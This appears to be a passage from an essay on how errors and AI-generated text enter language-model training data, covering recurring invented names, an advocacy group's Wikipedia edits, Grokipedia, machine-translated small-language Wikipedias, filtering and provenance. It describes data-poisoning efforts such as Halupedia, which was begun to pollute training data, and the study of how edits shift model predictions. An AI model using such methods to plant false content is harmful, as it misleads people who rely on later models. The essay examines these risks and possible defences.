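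*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a case that did start with AI. Language models often reuse the same invented names, such as "Dr. Sarah Chen". Models trained further on AI-written documents learned the intended facts, but also the documents' recurring characters. Zenodo, a site where researchers deposit their work, has 1,655 records that list such characters as authors, and other databases can copy those records automatically. A model can presumably also learn an invented prize that keeps appearing in chemists' biographies.

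### Encyclopedia edits, and Grokipedia itself

The nearest evidence about encyclopedias comes from accurate edits. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits to Wikipedia by a group of animal welfare advocates. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on the added passages and another on unrelated Wikipedia text, then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model's prediction is split between. On text about animal welfare, the original model scored 11.9, the copy trained on the added passages 8.4, and the copy trained on unrelated text 12.4.

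Brazilek and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle a topic. A model given extra training on 118 passages about animal welfare will naturally get better at predicting such passages, but in normal training those edits would be a tiny share of the text. The researchers acknowledge that they measured prediction rather than what a chatbot tells people, and one of them belongs to the group that made the edits.

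In that study, the most influential passages tended to contain specific commitments, organisations and years, while vague statements of a politician's position had less effect. Invented details in a biography are often just as specific, so a model may learn them fairly easily.

There seems to be no published evidence that any named model was trained on Grokipedia's text, or that a false entry there changed what a model says when it doesn't look anything up. This is only weak evidence that Grokipedia's errors stay out of training, because most developers don't publish their training data and many of the models studied were trained before the site launched 13 months ago. Reports of ChatGPT citing Grokipedia are about live search, not training.

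Researchers could test whether Grokipedia's errors enter training by comparing two versions of the same model, one trained only on text from before October 2025 and one trained on later text as well. They would turn off web search and ask both about false details that first appeared in Grokipedia. If only the newer version repeated many of them, training would be the likely reason, though a single match could be a coincidence. For a model with published training data, such as OLMo, they could also search the data for the false sentences.

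### Halupedia and machine-translated Wikipedias

Bartłomiej Strama and Tomasz Mamala launched Halupedia, an encyclopedia made entirely of hallucinations, in 2026. The project began as a way to pollute AI training data. When someone clicks a link to an entry that doesn't exist yet, a language model writes it, often with fake history, scholars and citations. Readers choose many of the titles, some of which are offensive or based on internet jokes.

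Halupedia is probably less dangerous to later models than it sounds. Developers can block a single well-known website, and most of its entries are about imaginary subjects, which few people will ask about. The risk is greater if an invented scholar shares a name with a real one, or if other sites copy an entry without naming the source. There is no known case of a model learning a false claim from Halupedia.

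Small-language editions of Wikipedia are a more serious problem because people wrote them in good faith and developers trust them. In 2025 Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic edition, found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, increasingly with translation software. He asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

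A bad article in English is one of billions of pages available for training. A language with few speakers may have little text online besides Wikipedia, and Common Crawl also tends to miss the sites of communities with a small presence on the web. If Wikipedia supplies half of a language's training text and half of that text is raw machine translation, a quarter of the training text is another program's output, including its grammatical mistakes. People may then use the resulting model to translate more articles, which puts the errors into the training text for later models.

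This is close to the replacement of human text that Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic for the web as a whole. In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that model collapse will harm communities with few resources the most. That seems right for small languages, though the paper argues this rather than measuring it. The direct remedy is more text from fluent speakers, and a few hundred good articles may help more than thousands of translated ones.

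### Filters, records of origin and retrieval

A filter meant to remove errors from training data can make things worse if it prefers plausible text, because it can't distinguish a rare truth from a mistake by measuring only how usual a sentence looks. In Le's experiment, models trained only on their predecessors' output kept 20% of rare words when a filter discarded a random half of that output. They kept only 2% when the filter selected the text that a model of human writing rated most probable. With a filter that favoured rare words, they kept 56%, but more errors also remained.

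Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that choosing training data by its resemblance to an incomplete set of real examples speeds up the loss of rare material. For example, a hospital that selected medical text by comparing it with its own records could discard accurate text about diseases its patients never had. Combining information from several institutions reduced the loss.

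Software that detects AI writing, such as the system in *SynthSentry* (2026), does not check whether claims are true. A developer who removed all AI text from training data would lose WikiCrow's good gene articles and keep the human error "vegetative electron microscopy". Filtering out that phrase would be easy, but as Snoswell and colleagues note, it would also remove articles that explain why the phrase is wrong.

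Checking facts is more promising where good databases exist. Alber and colleagues compared models' medical answers with a database of known medical relationships. According to the clinical review, this caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. A developer could probably check drug entries the same way before training. This would not help much with private people's biographies, because no database of their lives exists.

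Recording where text came from would make errors easier to correct. Shumailov and colleagues want AI developers to share this information, since AI text is hard to identify once it has spread. For an encyclopedia, the most useful record would include the source page and the date of the copy. Before each training run, the developer could then replace old copies with current ones and drop any entry that the publisher had withdrawn. This wouldn't remove an error repeated in a newspaper article that didn't name the encyclopedia. As a simpler safeguard, developers can use the large collections of text they already hold from before AI writing became common, though these lack recent facts.

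Retrieval makes errors in training data matter less, because a model that looks up a drug's official leaflet gets the current dose without retraining, although someone still has to write the leaflet.

Le also considers why people might stop supplying new facts. Someone who can ask a model has less reason to find out the answer independently, and if they then write about it, they repeat the model. In Le's equations, people switch to the model until its accuracy drops so far that asking it is no better than finding out for themselves. If finding out takes effort equal to 30% of the value of a right answer, the model's accuracy settles at 70%. If people can instead check an answer with effort equal to 5% of that value, and find out for themselves when it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Nobody has tested this with real users, and the exact numbers depend on these efforts being the same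 for everyone. But the result is a good argument for citations that take readers straight to the sentence supporting a claim, because they make checking easy.
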